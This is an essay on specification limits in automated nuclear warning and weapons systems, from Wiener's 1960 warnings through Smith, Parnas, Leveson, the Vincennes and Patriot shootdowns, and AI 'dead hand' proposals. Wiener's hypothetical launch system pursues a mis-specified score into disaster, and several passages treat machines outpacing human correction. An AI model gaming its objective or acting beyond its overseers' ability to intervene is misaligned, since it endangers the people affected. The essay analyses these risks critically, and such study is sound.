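The details of each alarm are more informative than the number of alarms because they show which checks failed, which ones caught the mistake, and how many were left. In November 1979, the satellites, the radars and the officers at three command posts were all checks on the false data before any decision to launch. In September 1983, the false data came from the satellite itself, and for the first several minutes the remaining checks were mostly Petrov, his colleagues at the screens, and leaders who, if Podvig is right, intended to wait.

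## Can every contingency be specified? The argument from 1960 to 1988

Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 by noticing things the designers of the warning systems had not planned for. Mathematicians and computer scientists had been arguing since 1960 about whether designers could plan for everything.

### Wiener's war game and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the popular belief that machines must stay under their makers' control because they can produce only what their makers put in. Automation was spreading rapidly at the time. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

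Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who wrote it. It still played endgames clumsily, because it followed the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a crowded one.

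Wiener thought that learning machines might one day control "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Engineers would have to use war games, and the machine would learn to win by the game's scoring rules. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country.

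Suppose an automated launch system is designed to maximize a score. It gains one point for each enemy missile its side destroys and loses one for each of its side's missiles that the enemy destroys. In a crisis, waiting leads to a peaceful settlement and scores 0. A first strike destroys 900 enemy missiles, and the enemy destroys 300 in return, so striking scores 600. The system therefore strikes, as designed, even though the surviving enemy missiles then destroy its own country's cities. The designers could add cities to the score, but then they would also have to think of fallout, allies and harvests, and decide how many points each was worth.

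Wiener also worried about speed, because people can correct a machine only if they find out in time what it is doing. He compared people who find out too late to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his nerves don't signal where his limbs are. An off switch is likewise useless to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

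Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, journalists enjoyed the quarrel, and at least one newspaper presented Samuel's answer as reassurance from IBM's experts.

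Samuel was right that a machine's behaviour comes from its designers. In the invented war game, every point in the score came from them. But Wiener's case depended on whether designers can foresee what their instructions will lead to, and Samuel's own program suggests that they cannot always do so, since he could not predict its play well enough to beat it. A 1977 article in Creative Computing made the same objection to Samuel's kind of argument, saying that a person who can write a program cannot necessarily predict what it will do.

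Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in a draft of these comments he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). By then no learning machine was known to control a nuclear weapon, so the most important fear had hardly been tested. The faults in Minuteman's INHIBIT rule were also human failings in Samuel's sense, but that did not make them less dangerous.

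### Doubts about anti-missile software in 1969

Wiener's machine was hypothetical, but in March 1969 President Nixon announced a real system, Safeguard, whose computers would aim nuclear interceptors at incoming missiles. Time's *An ABM Primer* explained that its main purpose was to protect American missiles from a surprise attack. It would also give cities some protection if an enemy launched a few missiles, whether by accident or on purpose. (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile.)

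One of the sceptics was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had directed the Pentagon's early funding of interactive computing. In a chapter of *ABM; an evaluation of the decision to deploy an antiballistic missile system* (Chayes, Wiesner and Bethe, 1969), he argued that the builders of large software systems had repeatedly underestimated the time and money they needed and had expected too much of the result. Such systems became dependable through use, as people ran into errors and corrected them. An anti-missile system would get no such practice, because it might well fight only one real battle.

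Other critics pointed out that much simpler systems had failed when they were new. Computer Professionals Against ABM, a group led by the textbook author Daniel McCracken, campaigned on the technical objections. Critics also made the political objection that Safeguard would shift life-and-death decisions from the president to junior technicians, or even to machines.

The engineers did get Safeguard working. Bell Laboratories had led the work, and its *Safeguard Supplement* (1975) described Safeguard as probably "the most complex real-time software/hardware system ever successfully undertaken". The engineers had tested a prototype in the Pacific and studied the data from each test until they understood every failure. These studies often led to improvements.

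That record is evidence against the view that such software was impossible to write, but it is much weaker evidence of how Safeguard would have performed in a war. The system became fully operational in September 1975, and within days the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. It never faced an attack, so nobody found out whether Licklider was right about the first battle.

### The qualification problem

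John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ran into a similar difficulty while trying to express ordinary knowledge in logic. In *Circumscription* (1980) he used the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. A simple rule would be that anyone with a boat can cross. But the boat also needs oars and rowlocks, they must not be broken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions one adds, somebody can always think of another:

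$$\text{boat} \wedge \text{oars} \wedge \text{rowlocks} \wedge \text{no leak} \wedge \dots \rightarrow \text{can cross}.$$

McCarthy called this the qualification problem. No one can list all the conditions under which a practical rule holds, and a rule that listed nearly all of them would be too long to use.

His remedy was to replace the endless list with a single condition:

$$\text{boat} \wedge \neg\,\text{abnormal} \rightarrow \text{can cross}.$$

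The program treats nothing as abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise. If it is told that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels something already proved, so McCarthy's method required a different kind of logic, which logicians call non-monotonic.

People reason much like this, and with a rowing boat it usually works well, because someone who has overlooked a leak can notice the water and turn back. In a missile-warning system, wrongly assuming that nothing is abnormal can cause a false alarm. Under a rule that an object crossing both of Thule's radar fans is a missile unless something is abnormal, a program with no information about the Moon would find nothing abnormal and report the Moon as a missile. If the rule were reversed, so that the program reported a missile only after excluding every other explanation, it might never report a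 real one. McCarthy's method lets a program act on an incomplete list of exceptions, but it can't identify the missing ones.

### Smith's argument about proof

McCarthy had also helped start program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. By the 1980s some people thought this could make military software trustworthy. Tests can only sample a program's behaviour, as SAGE's programmers had found, but a proof can cover every possible input.

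Brian Cantwell Smith thought that this hope rested on a misunderstanding. He belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 among computer scientists who feared a nuclear war. According to Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, its early members studied military planning documents and criticised them mainly on technical grounds. In the summer of 1985 Smith set out his argument to a congress of physicians in Budapest. It runs as follows:

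1. A program acts on a model of its subject. One that sets drug doses, for instance, might assume that the body absorbs a drug in proportion to the patient's weight.
2. Every model leaves things out. It has to, because nobody could use a model that contained everything.
3. The program's actions take place in the world, including the parts that the model leaves out. The drug goes into a real patient.
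4. Engineers write the specification in terms of the same model.
5. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore links the program to the model.
6. No proof links the model to the world.

Smith thought calling such a proof "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He preferred "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

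Even a tiny specification can miss its author's intention. Smith imagined a program that takes a number $C$ and has to find two numbers that multiply to give it:

$$A \times B = C.$$

Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This satisfies the specification, but the author wanted 2 and 7. The author then adds that neither number may be 1, but the program can return −1 and −14. If the author next requires both numbers to be greater than 1, there is no answer for 13, and the specification doesn't cover that case.

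Arithmetic is an easy case, because the author can see what is wrong with each answer. Smith's harder example was a contract for a refrigerator, which might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power and a certain volume. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a machine that flung out projectiles whenever somebody opened the door. The contract could also rule out good refrigerators, since any refrigerator will fail the temperature test if the customer unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. People who sign such contracts rely on common sense to fill the gaps, but the computers of 1985 had no common sense.

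### Would a proof have caught the Moon?

Smith applied this argument to the Thule alarm of October 1960. The program had not failed in terms of its model, but the model was too simple because it left out the Moon. Smith saw no reason to think that engineers would have discovered the problem even if they had written a formal specification and proved that the program met it.

He may have overstated this slightly. Thule's radar apparently timed each echo from the most recent pulse, so it gave the wrong distance for anything more than about 5,550 kilometres away. If the specification had required only the distance calculated from the latest pulse, a proof would have succeeded without revealing this error. But if it had required the true distance, the proof would have failed until someone added the assumption that every echo comes from within 5,550 kilometres. An engineer who read that assumption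 might well have asked whether anything farther away could reflect radar.

Smith acknowledged that people often find errors while trying to construct a proof, because they have to write their model down. Verification can therefore help expose a bad assumption, but it can't show that an assumption is true. Someone still has to read the list of assumptions and notice what it leaves out, such as radar echoes from the Moon.

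A more general objection is that Smith's argument seems to apply equally to bridges and airliners, which also depend on simplified models but which people reasonably trust. Smith answered that we trust a program mostly because it has worked for a long time where we use it, and because it could fail along the way without disaster. A nuclear battle offers no such experience. Simulations can't replace it because programmers build them from the same kinds of models, and a simulation that left out the Moon would not have set off the alarm.

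Smith also pointed out that very little about human behaviour can be proved, so a designer who wants a proof has a reason to leave people out of the system. But it was people who rejected the Thule alarm. A designer could instead specify only what happens inside the machine, for example that the program will raise the voltage on a certain wire. That can be proved, but the proof doesn't establish that the missile will launch only if the attack is real.

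He didn't think human judgment was a complete answer either, because people also reason with partial models. If it is alarming for a machine to decide within seconds whether to destroy Europe, it should also be alarming for a person to do so. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

### Parnas and the software for Star Wars

The most public version of the argument concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan launched in 1983 to develop a defence against nuclear missiles and which critics called Star Wars. Several layers of weapons, some of them in orbit, would attack missiles and warheads throughout their flight. A 1984 Pentagon study estimated that the software would need at least 10 million lines of code. The study's chairman was James Fletcher, whose committee had warned in 1961 that the analysts of Minuteman could easily have missed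 the missile's worst failure mode.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel that advised the project on computing and resigned from it in June 1985. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to it in principle. But in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust this software, for several reasons:

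- The Soviet Union would design the warheads and decoys, and could change them after the programmers had finished.
- An attack would destroy some of the sensors, weapons and computers during the battle, and the rest would have to carry on in combinations that nobody could predict.
- The programs would have to finish their calculations by strict deadlines, although the amount of work would depend on the attack.
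- No one could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war.
- The battle would be over long before a programmer could find and correct an error.

Parnas also explained why engineers can't test software the way they test a bridge. A bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will almost certainly hold at 15, because small changes in load have small effects. In a program, a tiny change in the input can trigger instructions that have never run before. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line on the way from Hawaii to Japan. The pilots lost their navigation and much of their communications, and got back by following their tanker aircraft in clear weather. Programmers fixed the fault within 48 hours, but a missile attack would be over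 much sooner than that.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Group, published its reply that December. The group agreed that one huge, centrally controlled program would be very hard to trust, but it blamed the centralized design. It proposed many battle stations that would coordinate only loosely. Engineers could test one station thoroughly, then a few together, and infer how the whole system would behave. If some stations failed, the others would keep working.

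Loose coordination wastes ammunition. Suppose 100 stations each fire one perfect shot at 100 warheads, and each picks its target at random. The chance that a particular warhead escapes is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so about 37 get through, whereas perfect coordination would stop them all. With three shots per station, about five get through. The Eastport Group was willing to pay for extra weapons in exchange for simpler software, which seems a sensible bargain if it really makes the system testable.

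Parnas doubted that it would. The stations would still need to share information, for instance to tell warheads from decoys, and the more they shared, the more they would behave like one large program. Independence also gives no protection against an error that all the stations have in common. If they run the same software, a new decoy that fools one station will fool them all. SAGE's standby computer had the same weakness. Testing in parts therefore helps with the problem of size but does little to prepare the system for an enemy who does something unexpected.

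Some defenders of the project replied that software doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Halpern (2005) later argued against Parnas in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, published in The New Atlantis. He conceded that nearly all commercial software has errors, but denied that this makes missile defence impossible. He is partly right, since a defence that works most of the time might well stop a single missile fired by accident.

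But how much imperfection is acceptable depends on the weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, air defences in the Second World War could deter bombers by shooting down only 10% of them on each raid, because the bombers had to attack repeatedly. After ten raids with such losses, only about 35% of the original force would be left. A nuclear attack, by contrast, may come only once, and a single warhead can destroy a city.

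The Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) concluded that the system would have a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

### Borning's question

In 1987 Borning asked the general question behind these disputes: how far can people "state and codify" their intentions in a computer system "so that all circumstances are covered"? He thought the difficulty of doing this was the main long-term barrier to making complex systems reliable.

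According to Borning, engineers with a list of possible inputs can use formal methods to prove that a specification gives an action for every one of them and doesn't contradict itself. They cannot prove that the list of events in the outside world is complete.

A catch-all rule seems to be an easy way round this. A computer can receive only a limited number of different signals, so a specification that ended with a rule such as "for any other signal, report an unknown object" would prescribe a response to every possible input.

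The trouble is that different circumstances can produce the same signal. Let $w$ be what is actually happening and $s(w)$ the signal that reaches the computer. The specification is a rule $f$ that turns signals into responses. If

$$s(\text{missile}) = s(\text{Moon}),$$

then

$$f(s(\text{missile})) = f(s(\text{Moon})),$$

and no rule, however long, can give the right response to both. This happened with the distances calculated at Thule, and Lincoln Laboratory's remedy of changing the radar's frequency worked by altering $s$. Covering every input is therefore possible, and sometimes easy, but it isn't the same as covering every contingency.

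A catch-all rule must also prescribe an action. "Report an unknown object" leaves the decision to an officer. In a system with no officer, the designers must choose whether to block or permit the launch. Minuteman's engineers faced this choice when they decided what a silo should do if its control signal stopped.

Borning found a similar gap in Richard Garwin's plan for missiles that a coded command would arm in flight. Garwin had calculated the risk that random signals would imitate a 20-digit code. Even at 1,000 signals a minute, the chance in a year is about

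$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 525{,}600}{10^{20}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-12},$$

or one in 190 billion. Borning accepted the calculation as far as it went but considered it "most misleading", because it ignored everything else that might go wrong. For example, satellites might report an attack that wasn't happening, and someone might then send the correct code.

Engineers often write programs without a separate specification. In 1979 operators shut down five American nuclear reactors because of an error in a program that predicted how well the reactors would survive an earthquake. The program added positive and negative numbers when it should have added their sizes, so +3 and −3 would give 0 instead of 6. Borning wasn't sure whether to call this an error in the program or in the specification, since probably nobody had written a separate specification that a proof could have compared the program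 with.

### A 17-million-line proof

Smith's argument from program length has not lasted. In 1985 he wrote that researchers had verified programs of up to several hundred lines, while Star Wars would need at least 10 million. He warned that length is only a rough guide to complexity, but the comparison made verification look hopeless for any large military system.

Verification had already grown a good deal by 2009, when researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib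 communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rough rate, the largest comparable proof, at 17 million lines, would cover a program of about 740,000 lines. The Star Wars software, at 10 million lines of code, would need about 230 million lines of proof, about 14 times as many. In 1985 the software was perhaps 20,000 times too long for the methods of the day. The rate might be worse for a battle-management system than for seL4, but size alone no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle.

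This is because a checker like Lean applies a small set of fixed rules to one step at a time. People can trust an argument without following all of it, as long as they trust the checker and make sure the statement it checked is the one they meant.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the second task is manageable. The statement is short and concerns only numbers, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Smith had anticipated this case, noting that mathematics is unusual because its subject matter already consists of models and abstract structures, so there is hardly any gap between model and world.

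A warning system has to deal with clouds, satellites, test tapes and the Moon. A proof about its software would start from assumptions about how those things behave, and checking more lines would not make the assumptions true. Even a flawless Lean proof of every line of Thule's program would not have prevented the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the radar picked up the rising Moon, if the proof's assumptions had left out echoes from the Moon.

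AI may nevertheless help with the assumptions as well as the proofs. Engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, and this was in print long before Thule opened, so a system trained on the literature could well have identified the problem. Such help would make the list of contingencies longer and better, which would be very useful, but it would not prove that the list was complete.

### Leveson and the accidents in which nothing failed

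Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software safety for about forty years, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from faulty requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers had asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing.

Most of the errors left after testing are likely to be in the requirements, even though programmers often make coding mistakes, because testers check the program against the requirements. Suppose a new system contains 1,000 coding errors and 100 requirements errors. Testing might remove 99% of the coding errors but only 10% of the requirements errors, leaving 10 coding errors and 90 requirements errors. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is not in much doubt. Better testing against the same requirements would make the share of requirements errors even higher.

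Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software, written as its programmers had been instructed, treated the signal as a sign of landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would affect each other.

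In another of her cases, a Navy pilot followed test instructions to aim at the aircraft in front of him and fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

Leveson developed a method called STPA for finding such problems in advance. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, both people and machines, with the commands each one gives and the information it gets back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous and how those circumstances could arise even if every part worked properly. In 2005, shortly before the American missile-defence system entered service, analysts used the method to look for ways it might launch an interceptor by mistake. They published their findings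 as an analysis of a fictional system.

Two scenarios required no component to fail. In the first, the fire-control computer would enable a launcher if an operator entered a "weapons free" command and the system was tracking at least one active target. Operators could choose when the computer stopped treating a target as active, such as after its predicted time of impact. If an operator switched off all these options, old targets would stay active indefinitely, and a mistaken command could enable the launcher when there was nothing in the sky. In the second, a command meant for a test could reach the real launcher during a short period when the system was switching from a simulator to live interceptors.

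STPA partly fills the gap that Smith described. Leveson traces many accidents to a controller whose model of the situation no longer matches reality, and STPA gives engineers a systematic way to look for such mismatches. Analysts must still imagine the circumstances, but unlike a list of broken parts, STPA makes them consider how working parts interact.

Leveson also insists that engineers settle the requirements of a safety-critical system before they start to design it, and calls the arguments against this "nonsensical". Benington had become suspicious of that practice after his experience with SAGE. The best evidence for Leveson's view is the space shuttle's software, which had very few errors in flight. She credits this to careful requirements and strict discipline. But Borning described a fault in that software that delayed the first launch. A correction to an earlier timing error had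 introduced a 1 in 67 chance that the shuttle's computers would start up out of step with one another. Careful specification clearly helps. Running the system also helps, but a nuclear force can be run much less than a shuttle can.

She also advises keeping critical devices simple. She attributes the absence of accidental nuclear explosions partly to mechanical safeguards that work without software. In such designs, a barrier isolates the detonators from stray electricity and opens only for an unusual signal that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. In a fire, a vital part stops working before the barrier fails. The designers did not need to list every crash, fire or lightning strike, because a few physical properties keep the weapon safe in nearly all of them. A system that has to recognise an attack within minutes cannot be nearly as simple.

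## Automated firing and nuclear command since 1988

No automated launch system is known to have fired a nuclear weapon by mistake. But automated air defences have shot down the wrong aircraft, and investigators could use the systems' recorded data to work out how human and computer errors had combined.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

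The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and automates much of the aiming and firing. The crew still had to identify each aircraft's type. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and concluded that Aegis had recorded the flight accurately. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet, although the crew had reported a fighter diving at the ship.

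The first mistake concerned the transponder, a radio that answers queries with a code. The airliner's transponder sent only an ordinary code, but a sailor also saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had pointed his query equipment at Bandar Abbas, and its search area did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, so the military code may have come from a plane on the ground there.

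In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, another sailor called out that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, and later explained that he had "reacted to people" he trusted. Yet other operators were reading out the correct altitude in radio warnings to the airliner, first 4,000 feet and then, about two minutes later, 7,000.

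Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another possible cause:

1. Aegis labelled the airliner as track 4474.
2. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, labelled the same aircraft 4131. The *Vincennes*'s computer matched the two tracks and kept 4131.
3. The number 4474 then went to an American Navy jet far away.
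4. The captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

This would explain how several people made the same mistake. It doesn't fully explain the reports of a descent, because the sailor who kept making them remembered that the number had changed.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the matter, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He also thought the false F-14 identification made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat any possible enemy the same way. If Crowe was right, the local command's standing instruction to its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran,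 including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy" may have mattered as much as any misreading. A catch-all rule like this lets a specification cover every input, but this one gave most aircraft the wrong label.

The captain of the *Sides* had judged correctly that the aircraft was civilian. He said nothing, because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

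The crew's version was also the first to reach the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first announced that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The data tapes showed that both statements were false.

### Patriot in 2003

When US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, the computer made the mistake and people accepted it. The Army used the batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped them all.

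On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Register (2004) reported that a British inquiry blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and an inexperienced American crew who relied heavily on technology. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) included early accounts that the Tornado was also outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft as it returned.

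Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Several Patriot radars close to one another were probably tracking the same aircraft, and in those conditions their pulses could combine to produce "ghost tracks", the paths of missiles that did not exist.

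The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The two friendly aircraft shot down amount to one in about 20,500 sorties. But Patriot crews fired on only nine enemy missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of their eleven targets, or 18%. Most missile warnings are false for the same reason, because real attacks are so rare.

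The Army had designed Patriot to defend against heavy missile attacks, in which people would react too slowly. The system therefore ran largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control. It also remained "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

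### Did the faults begin with the contractors?

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that investigators usually start too late in a system's history. By his count, the 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, coding and testing in order. Users see the system near the end, when changes are expensive. This leaves them with confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses, and known faults that nobody will pay to correct.

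His best evidence is that Aegis lacked a display showing at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, asked for one in the mid-1970s and recalled screaming at his boss about it. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare numbers from different moments, in their heads or on paper. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. After the disaster, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding almost exactly the display Jaffe had asked for.

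Ding's account of Patriot relies on John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied its crews for decades. Hawley tested an early control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Testers had also found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody had corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

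An earlier Patriot failure fits the theory even better. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact binary form. Its stored value was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error was

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds},$$

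in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The radar therefore looked for the missile in the wrong place. Engineers knew of the problem and had written a correction, but they did not hurry because they assumed that nobody would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The soldiers at Dhahran could have told them otherwise.

The *Vincennes* is a weaker case. Jaffe's display might have prevented the report of a dive, but not the false F-14 identification or the order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an enemy. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents, and he shows that waterfall development preceded each one. But the American military developed most of its software that way, including software that never caused an accident, so the three cases can't show how much the method increased the risk. His fourth case is a success, a flight-planning tool that Air Force programmers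 continually improved with its users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, they repaired it within 12 hours of an overload. But an error in that program would probably have sent an aircraft to the wrong place, which is much less serious than shooting one down.

Ding's remedy would also be hard to apply to nuclear command. Jaffe knew what was wrong with the Aegis display because he had used similar equipment in combat. No missile officer has handled a nuclear attack, so users can report only what they learn from exercises and false alarms. Ding himself doubts that nuclear command should replace a written specification with constant revision.

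### A proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that a surprise attack might destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation. They concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

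Lowther and McGiffin wanted the system to detect an attack, choose among responses that leaders had settled beforehand, and direct the forces. Their proposal resembles the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 option of wiring the president's choices into the missile force, with AI to recognise the attack. Their system would probably be more dangerous than the Soviet system Perimeter, because Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. A system meant to overcome short warning times would have to act on warnings, which, judging by the false alarms, are the least reliable part of the chain.

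The case for such a system depends on whether a slow decision would prevent retaliation. The United States keeps nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea, and they would survive the loss of Washington and the land-based missiles. Their crews would still need an order to fire, but better communications, or authority delegated in advance to surviving commanders, could provide one without having a machine make the decision.

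Schwartz and Horowitz summarise several other objections. Engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy or terrorist group might hack one. Other researchers ran war games with officials, officers and academics, in which 11% to 21% of the groups that could hack an opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. A machine can also act faster than people can correct it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock-market value in minutes, and although the market recovered, a bombed city could not.

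### Threatening with a machine

A government might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows he is the only one who can still swerve. An automated launch system might work the same way, since a computer can be programmed to retaliate even if doing so would be suicidal.

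Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Every participant first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some then read that he had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, a decision he would make himself. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself.

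| Participants | Did nuclear use seem more likely? | Were people less willing to defy the threat? | Did an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear effect |

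The 2023 version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Removing that sentence made the second test harder, because a real system might let someone override the computer.

Oddly, the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were somewhat more inclined to give in to it. The difference was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought they would have a better excuse for backing down from a machine.

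The experiments probably overstate how well such a threat would work, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, nobody could be sure, since a leader can announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it. An opponent who suspects this has less reason to back down. If the leader really has given up control, a Russian radar error could start a nuclear war even if NATO obeyed the warning.

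### What changes when a machine learns

The systems that reported the Moon as an attack and simulated data as real followed rules that people had written. Today's language models, such as the ones behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text instead of being given a list of contingencies. That text includes accounts of radar echoes from the Moon, training tapes, sunlight on clouds and probably every false alarm in the published record.

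The complaint that machines lack common sense is weaker now that language models can often suggest exceptions their designers never considered. A rule-based program could treat a situation as abnormal only if someone had programmed that exception into it.

Engineers who replace a written program with a learned model give up much of their ability to find missing cases by reading the rules. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can read in that way, so they have to test it on sample situations and hope that these resemble the real emergency.

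Its rare errors can also be hard to predict, and they add up because warning centres make many routine judgments. In 1979 and early 1980, American command posts held about seven routine conferences a day about odd signals. A model that judged each signal and was wrong 3% of the time would have made a mistake about every five days.

An obvious remedy is to run several copies and take a vote. If each of five copies is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong only about once in 3,900 cases:

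$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.03)^k(0.97)^{5-k}\approx 0.00026.$$

Copies of one model are not independent, though, because they were trained on the same data. An unusual input that causes an error in one may cause errors in all of them, just as a programming error in SAGE would have affected both the active computer and its standby.

### Replaying the Cold War

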